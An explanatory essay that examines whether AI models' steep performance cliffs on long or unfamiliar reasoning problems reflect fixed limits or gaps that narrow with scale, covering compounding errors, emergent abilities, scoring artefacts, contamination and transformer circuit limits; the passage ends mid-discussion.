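# Do sharp failures on unfamiliar reasoning problems mark a fixed limit of AI models, or a gap that closes with scale?

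## What a performance cliff is and four ways to read one

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs. The model almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost always failed with eight, which takes 255.

A performance cliff is a steep fall in a model's score when a problem's length, wording or novelty changes slightly, or a steep rise when the model's size increases slightly. Some researchers take cliffs as proof that the models lack an ability, in which case a bigger model of the same sort will fail in the same place. Others expect the next model to get further, or suspect that the test is at fault.

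Cliffs appear along three axes: model size, problem length and distance from the training data. On the first, small models score near zero on a task and somewhat larger ones do well. The Hanoi case is a cliff in problem length. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a sharper one, in which GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, solved every algebra problem of up to four dependent steps and none of five or more. On the third axis, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes language models as fairly tolerant of mild changes in their input but liable to degrade abruptly under severe ones, such as a switch to another language or to highly specialised jargon. In practice the axes overlap. Long versions of a puzzle are usually also rare, and Shojaee and colleagues conceded that without the training data they could not easily say which of their puzzles was harder for a model.

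### Language models and what they have already seen

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training instead of writing rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes the main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet. In post-training, they refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check, for example by giving the correct answer to a sum.

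A model can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), adding "Let's think step by step" to a question is enough to make a large model write these steps, but in a single chain, one early mistake carries through to every step that depends on it. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

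An out-of-distribution problem differs in a stated way from the problems a model trained on. The difference has to be stated because there are several kinds. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) distinguishes new tasks, new lengths and new formats. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) sets a stricter standard for out-of-distribution *reasoning*, requiring that both the problem and the way of breaking it down lie outside the training data. A new puzzle may not meet this standard, because it may still break down into familiar steps in a familiar order.

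It is hard to say what falls outside the training data of a model trained on much of the web. Koplow and colleagues note that the training data are uncertain and that there is no agreed way to measure how far a problem lies from them. *OODBench* (2026) describes the same difficulty for models that handle images as well as text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids it with a smaller experiment. It used simple machine-written stories expected to contain no spelling mistakes, so any typo was new to a model trained only on those stories. This makes the novelty certain, but only for a toy model.

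The opposite worry is contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact duplicates, which repeat a test item word for word, from semantic duplicates, which share its logical core under different wording, so a model that learns to solve the duplicate can also solve the original. The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did about 76% of the competition problems from the site CodeForces. The best single method among the usual filters removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces, and all methods together removed only 0.57% of those for MBPP. The search covered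 only 1% of the pre-training data, so the true extent of duplication is probably larger.

That search was possible because Olmo's data are public, unlike those of most leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found none that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Outsiders can probe a finished model for signs of memorisation, but *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable across types of contamination, kinds of access and stages of training. So a claim that a problem was absent from the training data usually rests on indirect evidence. The problem may be newer than the model, or a program may have generated it at random from so many possibilities that a copy is very unlikely. Both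 are decent evidence against exact duplicates, but the model may still have practised on many problems of the same kind.

### Four readings

On the **ceiling reading**, a cliff means the model lacks an ability that more of the same training or computation will not supply. Shojaee and colleagues leaned this way when they wrote of possible "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the logic behind this reading, which is that a model that merely matched patterns should collapse abruptly as problems grow more complex, with inconsistent steps along the way. The prediction is reasonable, but an abrupt collapse is evidence for pattern matching only if nothing else produces one.

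On the **threshold reading**, the cliff is the visible effect of an ability that improves gradually. Each new model is a little more reliable at each step, so the cliff moves to longer problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this reading, arguing that models often know the plan for a long task but make mistakes while carrying it out.

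On the **artefact reading**, the test itself produces the cliff, through its scoring rule, an output limit, faulty questions or the software around the model. Test makers can check for some of these causes by sorting the failed answers, and without doing so they cannot tell how much of a low score is due to formatting. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark about arguments that can defeat one another, sorted 11,671 failed answers. Most stated a wrong judgment, while 10.4% were truncated, unreadable or missing the part to be marked.

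Finally, the **coverage reading** holds that a gap closes because training comes to include that kind of problem, and reopens on the next unfamiliar kind. Spiesberger and colleagues showed what this could look like by giving Olmo 3 further training on copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half the model had not trained on. On TrueDetective, a related set of mysteries, accuracy stayed flat. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model learned the benchmark's kind of problem and little beyond it. The control is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing yields about 24%, so the test may be too hard for the model to reveal modest gains.

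The readings lead to different expectations when something in the experiment changes.

| Change | Ceiling | Threshold | Artefact | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same kinds of training problem | Cliff stays put | Cliff moves outward | No change, unless the larger model's answers fit the test better | Little change |
| Longer chain of thought | Little gain past the cliff | Cliff moves outward | Gain only if the output limit rises too | Gain where the steps are familiar |
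| Partial credit | Steps needing the missing ability still fail | A smooth slope replaces the cliff | Cliff disappears if the scoring rule made it | Credit for the familiar parts |
| Task split into parts | Short parts succeed, joining them fails | Gain, above all if each part gets a check | Cliff disappears if an output limit made it | Gain if the parts are familiar |
| New kind of problem | Failure wherever it needs the missing ability | About as good as on familiar problems of equal difficulty | Depends on the flaws of the new test | Gap reopens |

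No single row is enough to choose between the readings. A larger model usually also trains on more data, so a cliff that moves outward between two generations fits the threshold and coverage readings equally well, and only a new kind of problem can distinguish them. Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, can make a gradual gain in reliability look sudden, so a smooth curve under partial credit fits both the threshold and artefact readings. The choice of reading also depends partly on what the score is for. For someone who needs all 255 moves to be right, the cliff is real whatever the curve for single moves looks like.

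More than one of these readings can be true at once. A model may lack coverage of a puzzle, make more mistakes per move as a result, and also reach an output limit.

### Three things called scale

Whether a gap "narrows with scale" depends on what is being scaled. Training scale is the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used to train a model. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, mostly on intermediate text and repeated attempts. New training methods and tools are separate from both, but companies tend to change all of these at once when they release a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

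The difference shows up on very simple tasks. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models can chain stated equivalences: if A goes with B and B with C, then A goes with C. DeepSeek-V3.2, used without a chain of thought, failed sharply beyond one link. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, made errors in about 0.04% of cases at three links and 0.78% at seven. The first pattern looks like a ceiling and the second like a threshold, and model size does not explain the contrast. But R1 differs from V3.2 both in how it was trained and in how much it writes before answering, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the improvement.

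Koplow and colleagues come closer to separating these explanations. They show a model the first terms of a hidden logical formula, plus 32 rows of zeros and ones, and ask for the next term; depth is the number of terms already revealed. Guessing succeeds once in 220 tries. A mid-sized reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, did much better at shallow depths than a related model without reasoning training, but was near chance by depth 31. Two far stronger models from 2026 also did worse as depth increased. At depth 15, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved six, but at depth 127 each solved only three in a hundred. When the researchers let these two models write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50 problems at depth 127 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49.

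Better models moved this cliff, and letting the model write code removed it over the range tested. Someone who reads the cliff as a ceiling can fairly object that the interpreter did the long computation, while those who read it as a threshold can reply that the model had to write the right program from data it had never seen. The result supports both points, and the remaining disagreement is about whether the test should measure a model with tools.

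### How small errors add up to a cliff

The threshold reading has a simple piece of mathematics behind it. Suppose a task has *n* steps, and a model carries out each one correctly with probability *p*, its step accuracy. Make three assumptions: *p* is the same at every step, errors are independent of one another, and the model never repairs a mistake, so that one error ruins the task. The chance of getting through two steps is then *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting through all *n* is

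success = *pⁿ*.

To find the horizon length, the number of steps at which success has fallen to some level *s*, set *pⁿ* = *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and so

horizon length = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

The lengths in the next table are the fewest moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with five, seven, eight and ten disks.

| Step accuracy | 31 steps | 127 steps | 255 steps | 1,023 steps | 50% horizon |
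|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The model in the top row solves a short puzzle fairly well but almost never finishes a long one, though nothing about the model changes between the first move and the last. In the column for 1,023 steps, the success rate rises suddenly from nothing to 90% while step accuracy gains less than one percentage point. When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer.

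People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun showed a slide calling models that generate text piece by piece "doomed". Sinha and colleagues started from his assumptions but argued that improvements compound as errors do, so gains that look negligible on short tests may multiply the length of task a model can finish. The two sides use the same algebra but disagree about whether the error rate can keep falling. If step accuracy could never rise above 0.999, the 50% horizon could never exceed 693 steps, so the threshold would be a ceiling.

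The formula also implies that using more inference compute to repeat attempts helps near the edge of a cliff but does almost nothing far beyond it. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. With *p* at 0.99, five independent attempts raise success on the 127-step task from 28% to about 80%. On the 1,023-step task, even a hundred attempts raise it to only about 0.3%.

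Splitting the task helps more, but only if each part is checked. If 1,023 steps are split into 33 parts of 31, and each part is verified and repeated when it fails, the model needs about 45 short attempts in all. Without the check, the 33 probabilities multiply back to the same 0.003%. Yet *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that segmenting a long repetitive task extended the reliable length roughly in proportion to the number of segments. If errors were strictly independent, segmentation alone should not have helped, and the study refers to correlated errors.

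Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to tasks measured in human working time. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, each model has a half-life, the task length it can manage half the time (its 50% horizon). The length it can manage 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) should then be about a third as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so success there falls off more gently than the formula predicts. Ord had noted that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have this effect, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that whether the failure rate is constant within a task cannot be inferred from curves of success against task length alone.

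On single puzzles, success can instead fall faster than the formula predicts. The formula implies that if a task becomes eight times longer, success falls to roughly the eighth power of what it was. A model that solves 95% of five-disk puzzles should therefore still solve about 65% of eight-disk ones, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved close to none. GPT-4o Mini's drop from 100% at four steps to zero at five is even further from what constant, independent errors would produce. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes the failures on its longest chains to compounding, using a 5% error per step as an illustration, but that rate would leave 54% success after twelve steps, where all seven models scored zero.

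The formula proves that a cliff can arise without a ceiling, but not that any particular cliff did, and the Hanoi cliff is too steep for the formula in its current form. Step accuracy may have dropped as the solution grew longer, as Sinha and colleagues observed on their own task, or the model may have stopped writing out moves. Either could produce a final score of zero, so telling them apart requires examining the moves themselves.

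## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

The best-known sudden changes in performance with model size are called "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. This rise could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

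Wei and colleagues took their examples from earlier tests of several families of models, many of them from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. The models saw a few solved examples before each question but had no extra training on the task. One BIG-Bench test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Scores on it stayed close to zero until models reached 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. The table gives some other sizes at which scores began to rise. Different developers reported results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for different numbers of topics.

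| Test | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, 3 digits | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Addition and subtraction, 4–5 digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
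| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (meanings of words) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The size at which an ability appears varies between models, so it isn't a fixed property of the task. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used about the same training computation. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Prompting matters too. Chain-of-thought prompts worked better than direct questions only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) links similar jumps on multi-step problems to prompt style and training on instructions.

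The last row of the table shows that an apparent limit can disappear in a larger model. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design, but at 540 billion parameters it did better than guessing. This one case doesn't show that performance on every task will eventually improve with scale. Wei and colleagues also listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than guessing, and acknowledged that performance on tasks far outside the training data might never improve much.

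### Scoring rules that produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these sudden jumps are artefacts of how answers are scored. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). For one token, the loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, a pattern called a scaling law, so the probability of getting a typical token right should rise smoothly too. Exact-match scoring requires every token to be right, which raises that probability to the power of the answer's length, the same multiplication that turns small errors per step into a sharp drop in accuracy. For a five-digit answer with independent digits, the result is as follows.

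| Chance that each digit is right | Exact matches | Wrong digits per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

On five-digit answers, a model that gets half the digits right scores close to zero under exact match, which counts an answer only if every digit is correct. Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 80% multiplies the exact-match score by more than ten, although the average number of wrong digits falls only from 2.5 to 1.

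To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, scores improved smoothly with size. They also generated many more test questions, and on this larger test even the small models had exact-match scores above chance. Their original low scores had therefore come partly from tests too short to register rare successes. Having few models to compare may also make a jump look sharper. OpenAI offered four sizes at the time, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the researchers could not measure how scores changed between those two sizes.

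For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published scores. In a list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. These were exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the model puts the most probability on the right option and none otherwise. The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks if those two metrics also score most of the tasks. Some jumps may be due to chance, since 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations in which one could appear.

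In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of several designs on images, because nobody had claimed emergent abilities for vision models. One family learned to compress and rebuild pictures, and its average error fell smoothly with size. When the researchers instead counted the pictures rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten digits and characters, by giving credit only when every image in a group was classified correctly.

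These experiments settle the arithmetic case fairly well, because the same outputs showed a sudden jump under one scoring method and not under another. They don't establish what to conclude about future models. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, presented the result under a heading claiming that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. The paper is more careful, and warns against reading it as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

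*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that it isn't clear that anyone can predict the all-or-nothing score, which is often the one that matters, from a related metric that improves smoothly. Researchers may also be choosing the smooth metric after they have seen the jump. A smooth curve in edit distance would have helped a forecaster in 2020 only if she had known to plot it and how to use it to predict the share of sums a model would get right.

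### Jumps at a given training loss

Some abilities still appear suddenly when tests are scored with smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by training loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved as it fell further. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same.

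To check whether the jumps were an artefact of scoring, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam sets with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat and then turned upward near the same loss. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, improved even before the threshold. But giving each of four options 25% yields a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and before the threshold the models did no better than that. They were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, but the score can improve smoothly while a model learns nothing about the answers.

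The evidence for a threshold is good for these models and these tests, though the continuous check covered only multiple-choice exams. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens, so it does not apply to a model trained on other data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports the wider pattern, but only while the mix of training data stays fixed. Under that condition, models with equal loss have similar abilities even if their size or architecture differs, but the relation between loss and ability is not always predictable, and sometimes a lower loss goes with a lower score. If the mix of data changes, the curve can change too, as one would expect if the coverage reading is right.

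The formula that Du and colleagues use to connect loss with size leaves room for both a threshold and a ceiling. With the amount of training data held fixed, the loss of a model with *N* parameters is roughly

loss = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α,

where *N*₀ and α are constants and *L*∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have. If an ability appears at loss η, the smallest model that has it is the one with

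*N* = *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α).

If the threshold loss η is above *L*∞, a large enough model will reach it. The required size grows very fast as η approaches *L*∞. If α were 0.1, halving the distance between them would multiply the required size by 1,024. If η is at or below *L*∞, adding parameters without adding data will never produce the ability. Models whose loss is still above η all score at chance, so their scores cannot show which case applies.

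### Training runs that succeed or fail by chance

Nearly all graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size. Training starts from random parameter values and uses the data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in the seed. On some tasks, the copies split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, with few in between.

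When runs at the same model size split into successes and failures, a gradual change can look sudden. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and a larger model raises the share of successful runs from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Researchers who do only one run per size will usually see something close to the most common score.

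In the clearest experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of a model at each size on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on sums of 40 digits, a mildly out-of-distribution length. To make the task learnable, the researchers had the models write their answers backwards and gave them markers for lining up the digits. At many sizes, the copies split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of copies scoring over 20% mostly rose gradually. The split also appeared under a continuous metric based on the worst token in each answer, so exact-match scoring had not created it.

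One change in this experiment was completely abrupt. Single-layer models were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but they never handled longer ones at any width tested. With enough layers, some copies could. So there was a real minimum size, and making a single-layer model wider did not overcome it. This minimum was well below the size at which most copies succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would have put the threshold too high.

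Larger models also show the split, although the researchers controlled less of their training history. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained 80 copies further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or higher. Guessing gives 25%, so the first group had not learned to reply with one of the four options. On the same mix, all the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above 25%. The smaller copies did too when MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mix. Much of this jump comes from learning the answer format and has little to do with reasoning, and either a bigger model or more practice questions produced it.

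In a test of English grammar, small models trained from scratch learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fit both the correct rule and a simpler false one. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, although they had the same size and training data. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. The six-layer models that scored 0% had learned the false rule, so their failure doesn't show that models of that size can't learn the correct one.

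*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same randomness in Pythia, a family of small open language models, both between seeds and in the training step at which an ability appears. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from one place in the text to another. Intervening on a small set of them could bring out an ability before it would have appeared on its own, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. The paper also recalls a proposal that reconciles sudden learning with smooth scaling laws. If a model learns a very large number of small skills, each abruptly but at different times, its average loss will still fall smoothly. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that any single ability improves gradually.

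*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, attributes some of the reported jumps to the choice of metric, but notes that researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations during single training runs. Researchers don't yet know which of these transitions reflect a real change in how the model works.

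### Predicting a jump from below

If small models improve before their scores on ordinary tests rise above zero, a precise enough test should detect the improvement. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model keep attempting a problem until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times. If the first success comes on attempt *K*, the estimated success rate is 1/*K*. This method can distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from zero, which an ordinary test of 100 questions cannot do.

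With such estimates Hu and colleagues fitted a law for success as a function of size,

success = exp(−*c* × *N*^(−α)),

where *c* and α are constants for each task. They fitted it to models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. A second series of models, trained on different data, gave 4.40% against an actual 4.28%. On Emoji Movie, where the model must name a film from a row of emoji and which earlier work had listed as emergent, the prediction was 0.31% and the result 0.26%.

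These are good predictions for such low scores, and they fit two readings. Success improved gradually with size, as the threshold reading expects, but the flat floor in ordinary tests was an artefact of making too few attempts to register rare successes. The highest predicted score was only about 6%, for a model less than twice as large as the biggest one used for the fit. The law also has no ceiling, because Hu and colleagues assumed that a sufficiently strong model can solve the problem. They therefore set to zero a term from an earlier step of the derivation, the leftover loss for each token that no amount of scale removes. If the total leftover loss were 1.2 instead, success would level off at exp(−1.2), or about 30%.

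The law failed on the least familiar tasks. BIG-Bench has eight "unnatural in-context learning" tasks, whose makers deliberately altered the patterns in the examples to differ from ordinary training text. On five of them, success grew faster and faster relative to the law as models got larger. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to tell whether growth accelerated. Compounding steps cannot explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step of a task follows their law, success on the whole task slows down relative to it, because the hardest step comes to dominate. They suggested that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, with a better one taking over as the model grows. That fits the curves, but they called their check of this idea superficial, and each task had only 20 questions. The method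 also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides small gains.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, to try to make the jump appear in smaller models. With more examples, scores leave the floor at a higher pre-training loss, meaning in weaker models. The researchers fine-tune many models on different amounts of data, fit a curve to how the jump shifts, and extend it back to almost no data to predict the point at which models without fine-tuning will start to succeed. As Zhao and colleagues note, the fact that fine-tuning brings the jump forward suggests that some small models have the capacity for a task but lack examples of it, which is close to the coverage reading.

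Other predictions have had mixed success. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that test accuracy often follows a simple law in training computation when one team controls the whole experiment. Across real models the laws frequently fail, partly because developers differ in their post-training, which can bring out very different abilities from similar amounts of computation. A more basic reason, given in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), is that if the curve has a break, the formula that describes the small models is wrong for the large ones, and fitting it more carefully won't help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) later replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that predicts the curve, but still describes reliable prediction of test scores as an open challenge.

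### Why a score near the floor cannot reveal a ceiling

Even without a break, low scores contain almost no information about where a curve will end. Suppose the score on some test follows an S-shaped logistic curve,

score = *U* / (1 + *e*^(*m* − *x*)),

where *x* is any measure of scale, *U* is the upper limit and *m* is the midpoint, the scale at which the score reaches half of *U*. One ability has no ceiling short of 100% and its midpoint is at 5. Another can never pass 30%, and its midpoint is at 3.8.

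| Scale (*x*) | Limit 100%, midpoint 5 | Limit 30%, midpoint 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 12% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 23% |
| 8 | 95% | 30% |

Far below the midpoint, the 1 in the formula is negligible and the score is roughly *U* × *e*^(−*m*) × *e*^*x*. The limit and the midpoint then affect the score only through the product *U* × *e*^(−*m*), which is 0.0067 for both curves. For any limit, some midpoint gives nearly the same early scores, so a low limit that the model approaches early looks the same at this stage as a high limit that it approaches late.

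Adding test questions is of limited help at *x* = 1, where the curves differ by 0.08 percentage points. A test would need about 110,000 questions for that difference to be twice the sampling error. Repeated sampling could give that precision, but the forecaster would also have to know that the true curve is exactly logistic, since a slight change in its shape would far outweigh the difference. At *x* = 3, where the scores are 12% and 9%, about 550 questions are enough.

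## Multiplication and the limits of a single pass

Very low scores cannot establish that AI models have a fixed limit, but a proof about their design could. Almost all large language models are transformers, which send a text through a fixed stack of layers to produce the next token. Computer scientists have proved limits on what a single pass through these layers can compute. People often connect these limits with long multiplication, which schoolchildren do by following a few rules and which language models used to do badly.

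In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's models of the time on multiplication, a logic puzzle and a dynamic programming problem. The puzzle gave clues that determine who lives in which house and with which pet. The dynamic programming problem asked for the numbers in a list that give the largest sum when no two of them may be neighbours. A program can solve it by solving smaller versions first and building the full answer from them. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew.

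To compare difficulty across tasks, the researchers drew each solution as a computation graph, with arrows from the inputs of each step to its result. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the last digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 and adding the carry gives 34, and joining the digits gives 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps.

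Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, a large share of all those up to sizes such as three digits by three. It solved new problems of the sizes it had trained on almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. Neither adding worked solutions to the training examples nor training for far longer changed this pattern. The longer training cost $50,000 for the version without worked solutions.

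The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of computations they had already seen. When GPT-3 answered correctly, the partial computations behind its answer had appeared in the training data much more often than when it answered wrongly. On problems that multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. Some digits also take very little multiplication to find, since the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first depends mostly on their first digits. This is good evidence for the coverage reading of GPT-3, although the link between correct answers and familiar fragments is a correlation, and the researchers could not examine the model's internal workings.

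They also argued mathematically that long computations must fail. Their argument extends the *pⁿ* formula by allowing for recoveries. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and let *c* be the highest chance that a wrong intermediate result becomes right again at the next step. The chance *s*ₙ of being right after *n* steps then satisfies

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε − *c*) × *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*,

and for long tasks this upper bound levels off at *c*/(*c* + ε). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, success on long tasks cannot stay above about 9%. With a recovery rate of 10%, the bound is 91%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that *c* was tiny, because they were thinking of a model that reaches the right value from a wrong one by luck. A model that checks its work and goes back to fix mistakes could have a much larger *c*, so the argument doesn't establish a ceiling for such models.

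It also concerns reliability and leaves open whether a transformer with ideal parameters could do these computations. Dziri and colleagues noted that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express.

### Rounds of computation in one pass

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, each position collects information from other positions through attention, which takes a weighted average of what they hold, and then processes the result with a small network. All positions do this at the same time. A model with 50 layers therefore does 50 rounds of work to produce its next token. A longer prompt adds work to each round but does not add rounds.

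For some problems, a few rounds are enough at any length. A single attention step can average all the votes in a list, which shows whether most people voted yes. Other problems seem to need more rounds as they get longer. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time, 1,000 times. Finding the final order by following the swaps one by one takes 1,000 rounds. Combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, takes ten rounds, or twenty for a million swaps. The number of rounds grows slowly, but nobody has found a method that keeps it fixed.

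Computer scientists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, so it corresponds to the number of rounds. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input is, and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The circuits can use threshold gates, which test whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. TC⁰ includes sorting, checking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and multiplying two numbers of any length.

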